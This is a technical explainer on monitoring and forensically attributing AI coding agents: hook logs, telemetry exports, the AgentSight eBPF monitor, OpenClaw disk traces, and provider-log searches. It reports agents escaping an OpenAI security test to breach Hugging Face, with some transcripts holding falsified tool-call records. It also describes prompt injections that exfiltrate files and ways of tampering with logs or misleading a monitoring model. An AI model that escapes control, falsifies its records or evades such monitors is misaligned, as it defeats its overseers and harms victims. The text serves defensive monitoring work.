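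Elastic found that agents routinely read credential files, because they look in `.env` files for connection settings. Elastic's search for such files would find the read of `config/test.env` in the checkout example, but among many others like it. Elastic suggests comparing each machine with its own normal level. On a machine with about four such reads a day, for example, twenty in an hour from outside the project would be worth investigating. That comparison would help detect an agent collecting secrets in bulk, but it wouldn't flag the single read that sent the database password to the model provider.

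The published search also checks only the file-path field. If the agent ran `cat config/test.env` through the shell, the filename would be in the command field and the search would miss it.

### What the hooks leave out

The vendor decides which events a hook can report. Scott Chacon's post on the GitButler blog lists six events for the beta version of hooks in Cursor 1.7. An operator could log a shell command before it ran but had no hook for its result. Cursor's documentation now lists 18 events for agent sessions, and Elastic registered hooks for 13 of them.

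Elastic says that its log doesn't include the prompt or the model's reasoning, "so intent stays out of frame", and presents this as a limit of the events that vendors expose. That is only partly right, because a hook for submitted prompts was among the original six, and the current documentation adds hooks for the model's replies and its "thoughts". Elastic didn't register any of these. The prompts are missing because Elastic decided not to collect content, and another operator could decide differently. Recorded thoughts would also be useful, though they are text produced by the model and may not give the real reason for an action.

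Some activity doesn't reach Elastic's script. Cursor has separate hooks for the files it reads and edits when it suggests code as the developer types, and Elastic didn't register those hooks. Cursor's cloud agents sometimes begin work in a read-only environment, where no hooks run.

A project can also include its own hooks, which Cursor runs once the developer has marked the project as trusted. The scripts these hooks start are child processes of Cursor but not tool calls, so Elastic's log may have no entry for them. An operator who finds a command under Cursor without a hook record therefore can't conclude that the developer typed it.

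Elastic says the log does not record tool calls by developers who sign in to Cursor with a personal account. This most clearly applies to the Linux machines, which receive the hook through the company's Cursor account. On managed Macs, the hook may still run under a personal login because the settings file is already on the machine and applies system-wide. An operator can test whether it does in a few minutes.

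The record also depends on settings and files that the developer may be able to change. Someone with administrator rights can remove the hooks or edit the script. On a Mac, even a developer without those rights can alter the log before Elastic Agent sends it. Any program running under the same account could also alter the log, including one started by a hijacked agent. Such a program could probably also add a fake tool call to the log by running the script with made-up input.

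To catch missing records, Elastic recommends looking for machines that stay active after their hook events stop, and comparing the log with an inventory of installed agents. Both checks can detect a developer who has switched off the hooks, but neither would detect somebody who deletes a single line from the log. The operator could also compare the log with an independent capture of the traffic between the agent and its model.

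### Built-in export from Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex also support hooks, but an operator can collect similar records without writing a script. Both can export telemetry through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending a program's records to a collector the operator chooses. The table compares Elastic's log with the two vendors' documentation, Anthropic's *Monitoring* and OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*.

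| | Elastic's Cursor log | Claude Code export | Codex export |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | no | no | no |
| Session identifier | yes | yes | yes |
| Request identifier | in the copy of the original description | yes | not among the listed fields |
| User's prompt | not collected | length only, unless enabled | length only, unless enabled |
| Commands and file paths | yes | only if enabled | not among the listed fields |
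| Tool output | not collected, according to Elastic | only if enabled | a short extract |
| Source of approval | no searchable field | settings, a hook or the user | settings or the user |

Claude Code gives every event a `prompt.id`, which stays the same until the user sends another message. In the checkout example, the settings file read, the code edit and the test run would all have the `prompt.id` of the request "fix the failing checkout test". Events from a later request in the same session would have a different one.

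The export can also help establish whether the developer knew about an action. If the developer clicked "Yes" for that command, the event records the user as the source of the decision. But Anthropic uses the value `config` for a saved rule, a permission mode, a company policy and an approval from earlier in the session, so an operator who finds `config` can't tell which of these applied. Much of Codex's normal work also involves no user approval, because in the usual preset Codex reads files, makes edits and runs commands in the project folder without asking, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

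Claude Code's export can include the email address and organisation of the account the developer signed in with, so an operator can tell a company login from a personal one. If the agent authenticates with an API key, or uses the model through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock, the export identifies only the installation and the session unless an administrator adds the user's name.

A beta feature of Claude Code could make process records much easier to match to tool calls. When an operator turns on tracing, Claude Code gives each shell command an environment variable called `TRACEPARENT`, which identifies the tool call. An environment variable is a named value that a program normally passes on to the programs it starts, so in the checkout example `bash` would pass it to `npm`, and `npm` to `node`. A monitor that recorded environment variables could then link the connection from `node`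 to the exact tool call without comparing times or command text. Anthropic describes the variable as a way to trace scripts from end to end, so an operator would have to build the tools to use it for security. A malicious program could also remove or change the variable.

Claude Code sends its events directly to the collector, so this method avoids the editable log file in Elastic's design. An administrator can lock the destination, but a developer can still switch off the export unless the administrator also locks the setting that selects the exporter.

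Codex's export settings belong in the user's configuration file. Codex ignores them in a project's configuration, so a downloaded project can't redirect the records to somebody else's server. Codex hides prompts by default, but its records of tool results include an extract of the output. If Codex ran `cat config/test.env`, that extract could contain the database password.

OpenAI uses this export itself, according to *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026). When endpoint software raises an alert about Codex, an AI system reads the original request, tool calls, approvals and results in Codex's logs, then passes its analysis to the security team. The sample settings have prompt logging switched on. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the AI system reaches the right conclusion.

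OpenAI also requires employees to sign in to Codex through the company's workspace, which addresses Elastic's concern about personal logins. Some of OpenAI's controls are requirements that users can't override, but the sample telemetry settings are in the ordinary configuration file, so an operator who copies them should check whether a developer can turn off the export.

A company whose developers use several agents has to combine records in different formats. Help Net Security's *Agent Beacon* (June 2026) describes Beacon, an open-source tool from Asymptote Labs that does this on the workstation. It configures the OpenTelemetry export in Claude Code and Codex, installs hooks in Cursor, and converts everything into one event log. Beacon doesn't monitor processes or the kernel, so it misses anything the agents don't report. Asymptote's chief executive, Justin D'Souza, says that EDR tools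 miss what an agent is trying to do, and that some early customers use Beacon alongside CrowdStrike's products for this reason. Using both makes sense, because Beacon wouldn't record the test program's connection either.

### Employee privacy

Elastic says its hook records of agent activity are also a detailed account of how individual engineers work. It compares them to logs of the internet addresses people look up, which are useful in bulk but sensitive for any one person.

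Elastic decided to collect the user's name and email address, the machine, the time, the tool, the command, the file path, the MCP server, the model and the session. Elastic says the script doesn't log file contents, prompts or the model's replies. Only the small team that runs the system has full access, and Elastic's general security roles can't read the hook fields. Before the company-wide rollout, Elastic published an internal page explaining what it would collect, who could search it and why, and linked to the page in the announcement.

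According to Elastic, staff asked about unusual cases but nobody objected to the monitoring. This is the security team's own impression, and employees may be reluctant to object to their employer. Still, telling staff beforehand gave them a chance to ask questions, and leaving prompts out of the log made the plan easier to defend.

Every log line includes a copy of the original description from Cursor, which may conflict with the promise about content. According to Cursor's documentation, this description includes the tool's output after a successful tool call, and the subagent's task when a subagent starts. If Elastic's script stores these descriptions unchanged, the log contains command output and some text from the conversation. The copy in Elastic's example is labelled "abridged", but it is unclear whether the script removes anything or the copy was only shortened for the article. A company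 should check some stored records before making the same promise to its staff.

The access rule needs a similar check. Elastic's published settings read each log line from a field called `message` and place the decoded values under `ai_hooks`. The rule for general security staff hides only `ai_hooks`, so they could still read the whole line in `message` unless another step deletes that field.

A log that leaves out prompts can still contain private or secret material, because commands can include it. The shell in the July case sent a password on the command line, and a hook would have recorded that command in full.

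An operator can also collect more than intended by accepting the default settings. In Claude Code, turning on prompt logging also turns on logging of the model's replies, unless the administrator sets the reply option separately. Beacon records everything it can by default, but Help Net Security reports that operators can configure it to leave out prompts, command output and code changes. D'Souza says developers need to trust that their employer uses the records responsibly, and plans to add more controls over who can see them.

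A company could store only the identifiers centrally, instead of collecting every conversation, and retrieve a particular conversation from the laptop when an alert justifies it. Cursor's description includes the location of the conversation file unless the user has disabled transcripts, and Claude Code's events share identifiers with its local transcript. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, so the company would have to retrieve them fairly quickly.

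## Matching model traffic to system events: AgentSight

Hook records and exported telemetry exist only if the agent program produces them. AgentSight, the Linux monitor that Zheng and colleagues presented in August 2025, copies the messages between an agent and its model without relying on the agent program to report them. It also records what the agent and its descendant processes do on the machine, and matches these actions to the messages. A second language model then reads the result and assesses whether the agent's actions fit its task.

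### Reading the messages

Agents exchange messages with their models over TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic, so a network monitor would capture only unreadable data. The agent program handles the readable text, passing each outgoing message to a function in its encryption library, typically `SSL_write`, and receiving each incoming one from `SSL_read`. An eBPF program can attach to functions like these as well as to kernel events. AgentSight uses this to copy outgoing text just before encryption and incoming text just after decryption, then joins the fragments in which a model's reply arrives.

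In the checkout example, the system events have no entry for the database password going to the model provider. AgentSight captures the request that contained the password, so an operator can search the text for it and find out when it left the machine and which process sent it.

The contents of the test program's connection to 203.0.113.25 are harder to capture. The program runs under Node, which has its own copy of the encryption functions, so AgentSight would probably need a separate probe on that copy to show whether the password was sent again.

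### Three signals

AgentSight uses three signals to link a reply from the model to the actions that follow it:

- **Ancestry:** the action comes from the agent's process or one of its descendants.
- **Time:** the action follows the reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Text:** a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system event.

Suppose the reply containing the request for the settings file arrives at 10:02:11.15 and the reply containing the request for `npm test` arrives at 10:02:14.90. With the widest window, the signals apply to the earlier event records as follows.

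| Event | Delay after the reply | Ancestry | Time | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `claude` opens `config/test.env` | 0.05 s | yes | yes | yes |
| `bash` starts with `npm test` | 0.12 s | yes | yes | yes |
| `npm` starts | 0.16 s | yes | yes | yes |
| `node` starts the checkout test | 0.51 s | yes | no | no |
| `node` connects to 203.0.113.25 | 0.88 s | yes | no | no |

The operator can link the connection under investigation to a reply only through process ancestry. This means following the process tree from `node` up to `bash`, then matching `bash` to the reply that contained `npm test`.

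Time is the weakest of the three signals. If Claude Code asks for permission and the developer takes 20 seconds to click "Yes", even the start of `bash` falls outside the window. Text can also match by coincidence, since a name like `package.json` appears in many replies.

Zheng and colleagues claim too much when they write that the signals together "definitively establish causal relationships", because they don't explain how AgentSight weighs the signals when they disagree or when two replies fit the same event. AgentSight also discards events from outside the agent's process tree, so it can't connect the agent to a scheduled job that runs a script the agent edited. Agent-Warden can trace that connection through the file.

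### A wrong match between two sessions

AgentSight can tell apart sessions that run in separate processes because each captured message includes the ID of the process that sent or received it. *Reverse Engineering Claude Code's SSL Traffic with eBPF* (2026), by eunomia-bpf, the open-source group that develops AgentSight, describes a capture with 2,985 events from one Claude process and 103 from another.

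That doesn't help when sessions share a process, as they can in VS Code's Agent Host. Suppose a company runs its own agent server as a single Node process, with session A fixing the checkout test and session B changing the delivery charges. Both models output a call to run `npm test` at nearly the same time, and the server briefly delays A's command for a permission check.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
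| 10:20:00.00 | reply in session A asks for `npm test` |
| 10:20:00.30 | reply in session B asks for `npm test` |
| 10:20:00.35 | a shell starts `npm test` for session A |
| 10:20:00.42 | a shell starts `npm test` for session B |

Both replies match the first shell on ancestry and text, but session B's is closer in time, so a monitor that chooses the most recent matching reply assigns the shell to B. If A's test then contacts an outside host, the operator will look for the reason in the wrong conversation and may find something there that seems to explain it.

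Different working folders would help to distinguish the two shells, and so would a tool-call identifier like Claude Code's `TRACEPARENT`.

### The second model

AgentSight turns the matched events into a structured log and sends it to a second language model with instructions to act as a security analyst. The model returns a written assessment and a confidence score. AgentSight runs these calls in the background because they are slow and cost money, so the assessment may arrive after any damage has been done.

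A model can detect a problem that nobody has written a rule for. For example, it can assess whether reading a particular file fits a user's request to build a C project.

An attacker might also mislead the second model, because the log it reads may include the text that hijacked the first. The attacker could add a sentence to that text for the second model, such as a claim that the company has approved the transfer as a security test. Zheng and colleagues don't report testing this. They also don't show how often the assessment is right at a given confidence score, so an operator can't treat a score of 0.9 as a 90 percent chance of an attack.

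Analysing the log also creates a privacy risk. In the checkout example, the log could contain the database password. If the second model runs at another provider, sending it the log would disclose the password to that provider too.

### What the evaluation measured

Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slowed Claude Code on three programming tasks. They ran each task three times with AgentSight and three times without it.

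| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Write code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compile a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The paper's claim of less than 3 percent overhead is based on the average of 2.9 percent, but two of the three tasks exceeded 3 percent. Three runs are also very few for tasks that depend on how quickly a remote model answers. The code-writing task took 1.1 seconds longer with AgentSight, which a slightly slower reply could explain. Zheng and colleagues don't report how much the runs varied. The results suggest that the slowdown is small, but they are too imprecise to compare with Agent-Warden's.

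The rest of the evaluation consists of three case studies. In the first, an agent had to download and build a C project. The project's README file directed the agent to a web page containing a hidden instruction, which led it to read `/etc/passwd`, the Linux list of user accounts, and send the file to a collection server. The command was disguised as a build step.

AgentSight recorded the whole sequence, from the page request to the transfer, in 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave the trace a high attack score because the actions didn't fit the agent's stated goal. The shorter record is easier to read, but the reduction in events doesn't measure how many of the matches were correct.

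In the second case, a research agent kept calling a web search tool with the wrong arguments. Each time, it received the same error, passed it back to its model and tried again. AgentSight flagged the unusual resource use, and the second model identified the repeated tool error as the cause. The captured conversation is especially useful here because a process monitor may record only a series of similar connections.

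In the third, six Claude Code subagents worked on one software project and produced 3,153 events after matching. The trace showed some of them waiting for others, and retrying because another agent had locked a file they needed. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a clearer division of roles could save time and model usage, but they did not rerun the project to measure the savings.

These cases show that AgentSight can produce a useful trace in situations its developers chose, but they don't measure its false-alarm or miss rate. A natural comparison for the injection case would have been an agent that reads `/etc/passwd` because its user asked for a list of accounts. Without such harmless cases, an operator can't tell whether the second model recognises attacks or flags any access to a well-known system file.

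### Whether the joined record shows intent

The captured conversation, which Zheng and colleagues call the "intent stream", records what the model received and what it proposed. In the injection case, an operator can use this record to find the hidden instruction and check that the instruction reached the model before the model proposed sending the file.

But knowing what the model read doesn't show why it chose an action. Suppose the developer asks Claude Code to make the checkout test contact the payment provider at 203.0.113.25, and an attacker has put a comment in the test file telling the agent to contact the same address. The model adds the connection. Both instructions were in the request sent to the model, and the traffic doesn't show which one led to the edit.

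An operator could test the comment's effect by sending the captured request to the model again several times, with and without the comment. If the model adds the connection in most runs with the comment and in almost none without it, the comment probably mattered. AgentSight doesn't run this experiment, but it captures the request text needed to do so.

Any explanation in the model's reply would be weaker evidence, like the "thoughts" that Cursor's hooks can record. Removing the TLS layer does not decrypt any reasoning that was encrypted separately.

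The second model can flag that sending an account list doesn't fit the task of building a C project, which is a good reason to investigate. But the mismatch alone doesn't show whether the cause was an injection, an agent that went beyond its task, or a request the developer made before the capture began.

The captured text may also be incomplete. Requests grow with the conversation, and as of February 2026 eunomia-bpf warned that a 512-kilobyte buffer limit could cut off large ones. If the end is missing, the operator loses the newest messages, which usually matter most.

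### Supported agents and local models

Zheng and colleagues argue that their approach will last because system calls and network protocols change much more slowly than agents do. This is a good argument for the kernel events, but to read the conversation, AgentSight must find two functions in the agent's encryption library, which the agent's maker can change in any update.

AgentSight's original probe worked while Claude Code used a shared encryption library with named functions. By version 2.1.39, Claude Code was a single 213-megabyte program with BoringSSL, Google's variant of OpenSSL, built in and the function names removed. When the developers tried the original probe on it, the probe captured nothing in ten seconds and gave no error message.

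AgentSight's developers repaired the capture of Claude Code's traffic with help from Claude Code. They downloaded a version of Bun, the runtime inside Claude Code, that still had its function names. They then copied the first bytes of the encryption functions `SSL_read` and `SSL_write` and searched the Claude Code program for the same bytes. The pattern for `SSL_read` appeared once, but the one for `SSL_write` appeared 13 times. They found the right match by comparing the distances between the functions, which were the same in both programs.

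The next test ran for a minute and recorded Claude Code's routine status and usage reports, but no conversation. The developers suspected that the conversation used a separate encryption path. After a long investigation, they found that nobody had sent a new message during the capture. An operator checking AgentSight after an update should therefore start the capture, send a message, and check that it appears in the record, since routine traffic alone doesn't show that AgentSight is capturing conversations.

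The table summarises coverage for version 1.0.29, mainly from the project's README, eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*.

| Agent | Encryption library | Source of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | BoringSSL, built into the program | captured traffic |
| Gemini CLI | OpenSSL, built into Node | captured traffic |
| Kimi Code, Grok Build, Python agents | not specified | captured traffic |
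| Codex | OpenSSL and rustls, both built in | local session files; traffic capture uncertain |
| Cursor editor | inside a framework file without function names | local session files |

AgentSight's support for Codex is uncertain because the README lists Codex as supported but omits it from the capture commands. According to a development note for AcTrail, a comparable monitor, the Codex program contains two encryption libraries, and monitoring it requires probes for both. One of them, rustls, doesn't use `SSL_read` or `SSL_write`. The maker of Heron, another such monitor, writes on Product Hunt that probes on those two functions miss rustls and Go's built-in encryption. Whether AgentSight captures a Codex conversation may therefore depend on which library handles the connection, so an operator should test it on the installed version.

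Even a successful probe would not be enough for Cursor, because its messages use a binary format that AgentSight doesn't interpret. The developers rely on Cursor's own session records instead.

When a model runs on the developer's machine, AgentSight's probes on the encryption functions may capture nothing. Local model servers often accept unencrypted web requests, which an agent can send without calling `SSL_write`. AgentSight would still record process and file activity. A monitor can copy unencrypted messages from ordinary `read` and `write` system calls, as the blogger njannasch explains, but the AgentSight README doesn't describe doing this for local models. If the agent loads the model into its own process, there may be no message for either method to copy.

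### What changed in the 2026 releases

AgentSight has become easier to set up since the paper. eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 0.2.9* (2026) finds the real program file behind a command name and checks whether it has encryption built in. AgentSight 1.0.2 added support for Kimi Code and Grok Build. By version 1.0.29, the live view and reports also worked on Windows and macOS.

The Windows and macOS versions don't capture traffic. They read the session files that agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI write. On Linux, the live view falls back to the same files and the current process list if it lacks the administrator rights that eBPF needs. The early README advertised "tamper-resistant insights", and according to the current one, a weakness of other tools is that an agent can disable or modify their logs. AgentSight has the same weakness when it runs without eBPF, so the operator has to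 check which source a record came from.

The README for version 1.0.29 doesn't mention the second model either. It refers to security suggestions without explaining what generates them, so the current release may not perform the analysis in the paper.

A full recording can be more sensitive than the agent's own log. For example, the February capture of Claude Code included the header with the developer's access token. Version 1.0.29 saves recordings in the current folder by default, which is often the project folder, so a developer might accidentally publish the recording with the code. An operator should choose another location and restrict access to it.

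To combine session files with the process list, AgentSight has to match sessions to processes. It uses a separate library for this, and the source code of eunomia-bpf's *agent-session 0.3.3* (2026) contains four matching rules, each with a fixed confidence value.

| Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|
| eBPF recorded the process, or one of its descendants, using the session file | 0.95 |
| The process or a descendant has the session file open now | 0.90 |
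| An earlier match to the same process and file still holds | 0.70 |
| The session and process have the same working folder and the closest times | 0.55 |

The programmers chose these values. They aren't measured success rates, so 0.55 doesn't mean that the match is right 55 percent of the time.

The last rule can match two sessions to each other's processes. It compares the time of each session's latest entry with the time each process started, and pairs the closest first. Suppose the developer starts Claude Code in the shop project at 10:00 and again, in a second terminal, at 10:10. The first session's latest entry is from 10:11 and the second's is from 10:40. Neither process has its session file open when AgentSight checks. The rule pairs the first session with the second process, because their times are only a minute apart, and then pairs the second session with the first process.

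| | Process started at 10:00 | Process started at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| First session, latest entry 10:11 | 11 minutes | 1 minute |
| Second session, latest entry 10:40 | 40 minutes | 30 minutes |

The smallest difference pairs the first session with the second process, which leaves the second session with the first process, so both matches are wrong. If the developer returns to the first session at 10:50, the rule switches to the correct pairs. Once both sessions have been active since the second process started, the rule matches that process to whichever session has been inactive longer, regardless of which session it is running.

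oobo, which links agent sessions to saved code changes, labels this kind of guess more clearly. It calls a link "explicit" if an agent hook reported the session and "inferred" if the link relied on a time window. An AgentSight operator can make the same distinction by checking the evidence behind each match. If only the folder and time match, the operator should look for a command or file name that appears in just one of the two sessions before attributing the event to either.

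## Reconstructing who asked for an action: a forensic study of OpenClaw

AgentSight can capture a conversation only if it is running when the agent acts. An investigator who arrives after an incident may have only the machine's disk. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines what OpenClaw leaves on a disk and how well those traces can show whether the user asked for a particular action.

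OpenClaw is a personal assistant that runs continuously in the background. Its user typically messages it through Telegram, WhatsApp or another chat service. It can run shell commands, edit files, control a browser and send email. It also runs tasks on a schedule, so the user may be asleep or away from the machine when it acts.

### How the researchers found the traces

Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw on a Debian Linux virtual machine and read its source code to learn where it was likely to store data. They then performed one action at a time, such as sending a voice message, adding a calendar event or having the agent start a subagent, and copied the disk after each one. They compared each copy with the previous one to list the files the action had created, deleted, renamed or changed. They filtered out the operating system's background activity and checked the remaining files against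 what they had typed.

This method gives good evidence of what produced a trace, because the researchers know what happened between two copies. It gives weaker evidence about a machine that someone has used for months. Gruber and Hilgert didn't test how long the traces last, and they studied one version of a program that was changing quickly.

### What the disk contains

Almost everything specific to OpenClaw is in a folder called `.openclaw` in the user's home directory. The runtime logs are in `/tmp/openclaw`.

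| Evidence | What it contains | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Settings and their backups | the model, chat channels and permissions, now and at earlier dates | the settings at a given moment are only approximate |
| Memory files | notes about the user, daily logs and facts the agent keeps for later | the current text may differ from what the model received |
| Session transcripts | messages, tool calls, results and any reasoning the provider returned | any program under the same account can normally edit them |
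| Scheduled jobs and run history | what the agent does unprompted, when it ran and how it ended | some runs have a transcript of their own |
| Subagent register | which subagent started for which task | entries can disappear within an hour or so |
| Runtime logs | the start and end of each tool call | OpenClaw deletes logs older than 24 hours |

The transcripts are the most useful of these. Each tool call has an identifier, and the matching result repeats it, so an investigator can pair the two without relying on timestamps or command text. Deleting a session usually leaves its transcript in the same folder under a new name. A message from Telegram also includes the sender's name, handle and account number, which identify the Telegram account but not the person using it.

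With Gemini models, OpenClaw forwards only the final answer to the user and leaves out the reasoning and tool calls, so a command in the transcript isn't evidence that the user knew about it. A message labeled `user` may also have been written by the agent. When the agent starts a subagent, the task it writes appears in the subagent's transcript as a user message. The session index may name the parent session, whose transcript contains the call that started the subagent.

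### What only a live monitor would have caught

Transcripts, settings, memory and run history remain after OpenClaw stops, but OpenClaw deletes old runtime logs when it starts. An investigator who restarts the agent two days after an incident to see how it behaves could erase the logs of the incident, so the investigator needs to copy the disk first.

OpenClaw assembles each request to the model from standing instructions, memory files, available tools and the conversation, but it also doesn't keep the complete request. An investigator can recover some of it from the transcript, which contains any memory file text that the agent read or edited with its own tools. The transcript doesn't record changes the user made to those files in a text editor. A capture of the model traffic would have preserved the whole request.

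Like the session logs of Claude Code and Codex, the transcripts omit connections made by the programs that a command starts. Gruber and Hilgert left memory and network traffic out of their study, so it doesn't show how much more an investigator could recover from a running machine. A hook log that the company collects centrally would at least survive the loss of the disk.

Other agents may leave much less evidence. Gruber and Hilgert compare their results with those of Walker and colleagues, whose 2024 study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building agents, recovered no structured records of tool calls.

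### Four answers to the question of who asked

Gruber and Hilgert attribute an action by tracing its tool call back through the transcript to whatever prompted it, such as a user message, a memory entry, a scheduled job or the agent's own earlier reasoning. They then classify the action as directly instructed by the user, interpreted from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent, or indeterminate.

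The following cases are invented. In each one, OpenClaw runs on the developer's laptop and uses the same command to upload the web shop's `sales.csv` to 203.0.113.25 at 18:00 on a Friday.

In the *directly instructed* case, the developer's Telegram account sent a message at 17:59 asking the agent to upload `sales.csv` to that address, and the agent's next tool call did so. The user chose the file, the destination and the action.

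In the *interpreted* case, the developer's message asked the agent to send the accountant this week's figures. The agent found the accountant's upload address in its memory and picked `sales.csv`, which also lists customers' names and home addresses, far more than the accountant needed. An investigator should classify the transfer, the address and the file separately, since one label for the whole command would hide that the disclosure came from the agent's choice of file.

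Nobody sent a message that day. The run history contains a routine disk-space check that the developer had set up. The agent found the disk nearly full and uploaded the file before deleting the local copy. The developer had asked only for the check, so the agent started the upload and the deletion itself.

The origin of the upload is *indeterminate*. The upload is in the list of scheduled jobs and the run history confirms that it ran, but no surviving transcript shows who created the job. The developer may have edited the list by hand, another program may have edited it, or the agent may have added the job in a session whose transcript is gone. If OpenClaw had run under its own account, the account that owned the file might have narrowed this down.

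A scheduled run may be carrying out a direct instruction, so the schedule alone doesn't put it in the third class. Gruber and Hilgert treat scheduled actions without a preceding user message as a sign of autonomy, but the developer may have asked months earlier for an upload every Friday. The investigator has to find the message that led to the job.

The classes also have no place for a third party. Suppose the agent uploaded the file because an email it was summarising contained an instruction to do so. The developer didn't ask for the upload, and calling it "started by the agent" would leave out the person who wrote the email. The agent might also have saved the instruction in its memory and acted on it a week later, in a session that doesn't contain the email. An investigator therefore needs to record where the instruction came from as well as the class, and to find out when the agent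 wrote any memory entry involved and what it had read just before.

### How far to trust the classification

The agent's written reasoning is useful for finding messages and memory entries to check, but a classification that depends on it alone is weak. OpenClaw stores whatever reasoning the model's provider returns, which for current Claude and Gemini models is a summary and an encrypted record. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative, but they also cite research in which models often failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers. In the accountant case, the summary might refer only to the developer's message even though an old note in the agent's memory had determined the choice of file.

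Someone may also have altered the transcript. Gruber and Hilgert suggest comparing it with the runtime log, which uses the same tool-call identifiers, and they published a program that does this. A call that appears in the log but not in the transcript is a sign of tampering. The comparison is possible only while the log exists, and it fails if whoever edited the transcript also edited the log.

Repeating a request on a test machine is less conclusive than with ordinary software. Gruber and Hilgert fixed every condition they could control and still couldn't make OpenClaw behave identically across runs. A request for a reminder sometimes produced a scheduled job and sometimes an edit to a file of periodic tasks. They attribute the variation to randomness in the model's output, small differences in the assembled request, and changing responses from outside services. Settings files and folder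 layouts stayed the same, while reasoning, tool choices and the agent's own notes varied.

The absence of a scheduled job doesn't show that the user never asked for a reminder. Similarly, a test run without an upload doesn't rule out the agent as the cause. If the accountant request leads to the upload of customer data in 30 percent of runs, there is about a 17 percent chance (0.7⁵) that none of five repetitions will produce it. A repetition that produces the upload shows only that the request could have caused it.

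### The Hugging Face intrusion

All of this assumes that the investigator has the agent's machine, but a company attacked by someone else's agent usually doesn't have it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026) defines *agent attribution* as the problem of tracing an observed interaction to the party who deployed the agent. The paper illustrates the problem with the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

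Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system and described a log of more than 17,000 events. The log let the company reconstruct the timeline and list the credentials involved, but the company could not tell which model was behind the agents, or whether a provider hosted it or the attacker ran it privately. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, based partly on logs from a code sandbox the agent had used.

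The agents belonged to OpenAI and had escaped from an internal security test. OpenAI held the records that identified them, and its technical report describes how the two investigations came together.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
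| 19 July | a security alert led OpenAI to unexpected agent activity in its own systems, with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside account its agents had used, and contacted Hugging Face again |
| 20 July | Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and reported that an OpenAI server name and the same outside account appeared in its own investigation |

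On 17 July, the two companies were in contact about the intrusion, and OpenAI had not yet connected it to its own agents.

The matching credentials suggested a connection but didn't prove one, because the agents had found some of their Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where another attacker could also have found them. OpenAI's report says only that the match made a connection possible. The server name and the shared account are much harder to explain by coincidence.

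The server name in Hugging Face's evidence belonged to OpenAI, which also complicates the account by Chocron and colleagues. They write, correctly, that the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI. OpenAI's report doesn't specify when Hugging Face noticed the name, or whether an outsider would have recognised it.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reviewed about 1,300 of OpenAI's transcripts for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that most were missing small parts and that about 7 percent contained some falsified tool-call records.

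### Searching a model provider's logs for a marker

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect the two sets of records deliberately. Suppose an unknown agent floods the web shop's support chat with refund requests.

1. The shop reports the problem to a body with authority to request a search, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body has the shop put a new, random case number in its next reply, and notes the time.
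3. The agent passes the reply to its model, so the case number enters the model provider's log.
4. The authority sends the case number and a short time window to the provider.
5. The provider searches its log for that window and finds the session and the account behind it.

In tests, the search found every code that reached the model's input. Some codes did not reach it, because agents often strip or summarise a web page before the model receives it. An owner who wants to stay hidden can also have incoming text rewritten, which destroys an exact code.

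For such owners, Chocron and colleagues tested combinations of ordinary features, such as a message's topic and tone. The authority secretly chooses five features and works them into what the agent reads. The provider then uses a classifier to look for sessions that contain enough of them.

| Test setting | Features required | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions that also matched |
|---|---|---|---|
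| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Web pages | 5 of 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Security exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

Axelsson's base-rate problem applies here too. If 10,000 conversations are active during the time window, a false-match rate of 1.5 percent adds about 150 unrelated sessions to the one the authority wants. Chocron and colleagues therefore describe the result as a ranked list for the provider's staff to review. A random code is far better evidence because an unrelated session is very unlikely to contain it. Deliberate rewriting also reduced the share of marked sessions found, especially in conversations, but it tended to damage the agent's work. None of the tests used a provider's real logs.

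The protocol would require a model provider to:

- keep the input and output of every model call for a limited period, with the time, session and account
- accept requests only from authorised parties, limit their number and keep a record of them
- search without revealing unrelated conversations to the requester or alerting the account holder
- review a match before suspending the account or handing over its details

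Keeping the logs reduces privacy the most, because they contain customers' source code and sometimes their passwords. Chocron and colleagues assume that providers keep such a log, and the protocol can't find a session whose contents the provider has deleted.

An empty result is hard to interpret. The agent may not have read the code, or may have dropped it before calling the model. Its owner may use a different provider or run the model privately, which puts the agent outside the protocol. In July, Hugging Face would have had to ask several providers without knowing whether any of them was involved.

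A search might have helped even after the attack had ended. Chocron and colleagues allow a search for any long string that the agent received, provided that it is unique within the time window. Hugging Face could have sent providers an identifier that its servers had returned to the intruder at a known time. OpenAI would have found it only if it searched internal research as well as customer accounts and its records gave precise enough times. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received had no timestamps for individual actions.

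A successful search identifies an account, but the account holder may be another victim. If a thief copied the developer's access token from `~/.codex/`, the search would lead to the developer. To check for this, an investigator can look on the developer's machine for a transcript that matches the session in the provider's log. If there is no matching transcript, the developer may have deleted it, or someone else may have been using the token.

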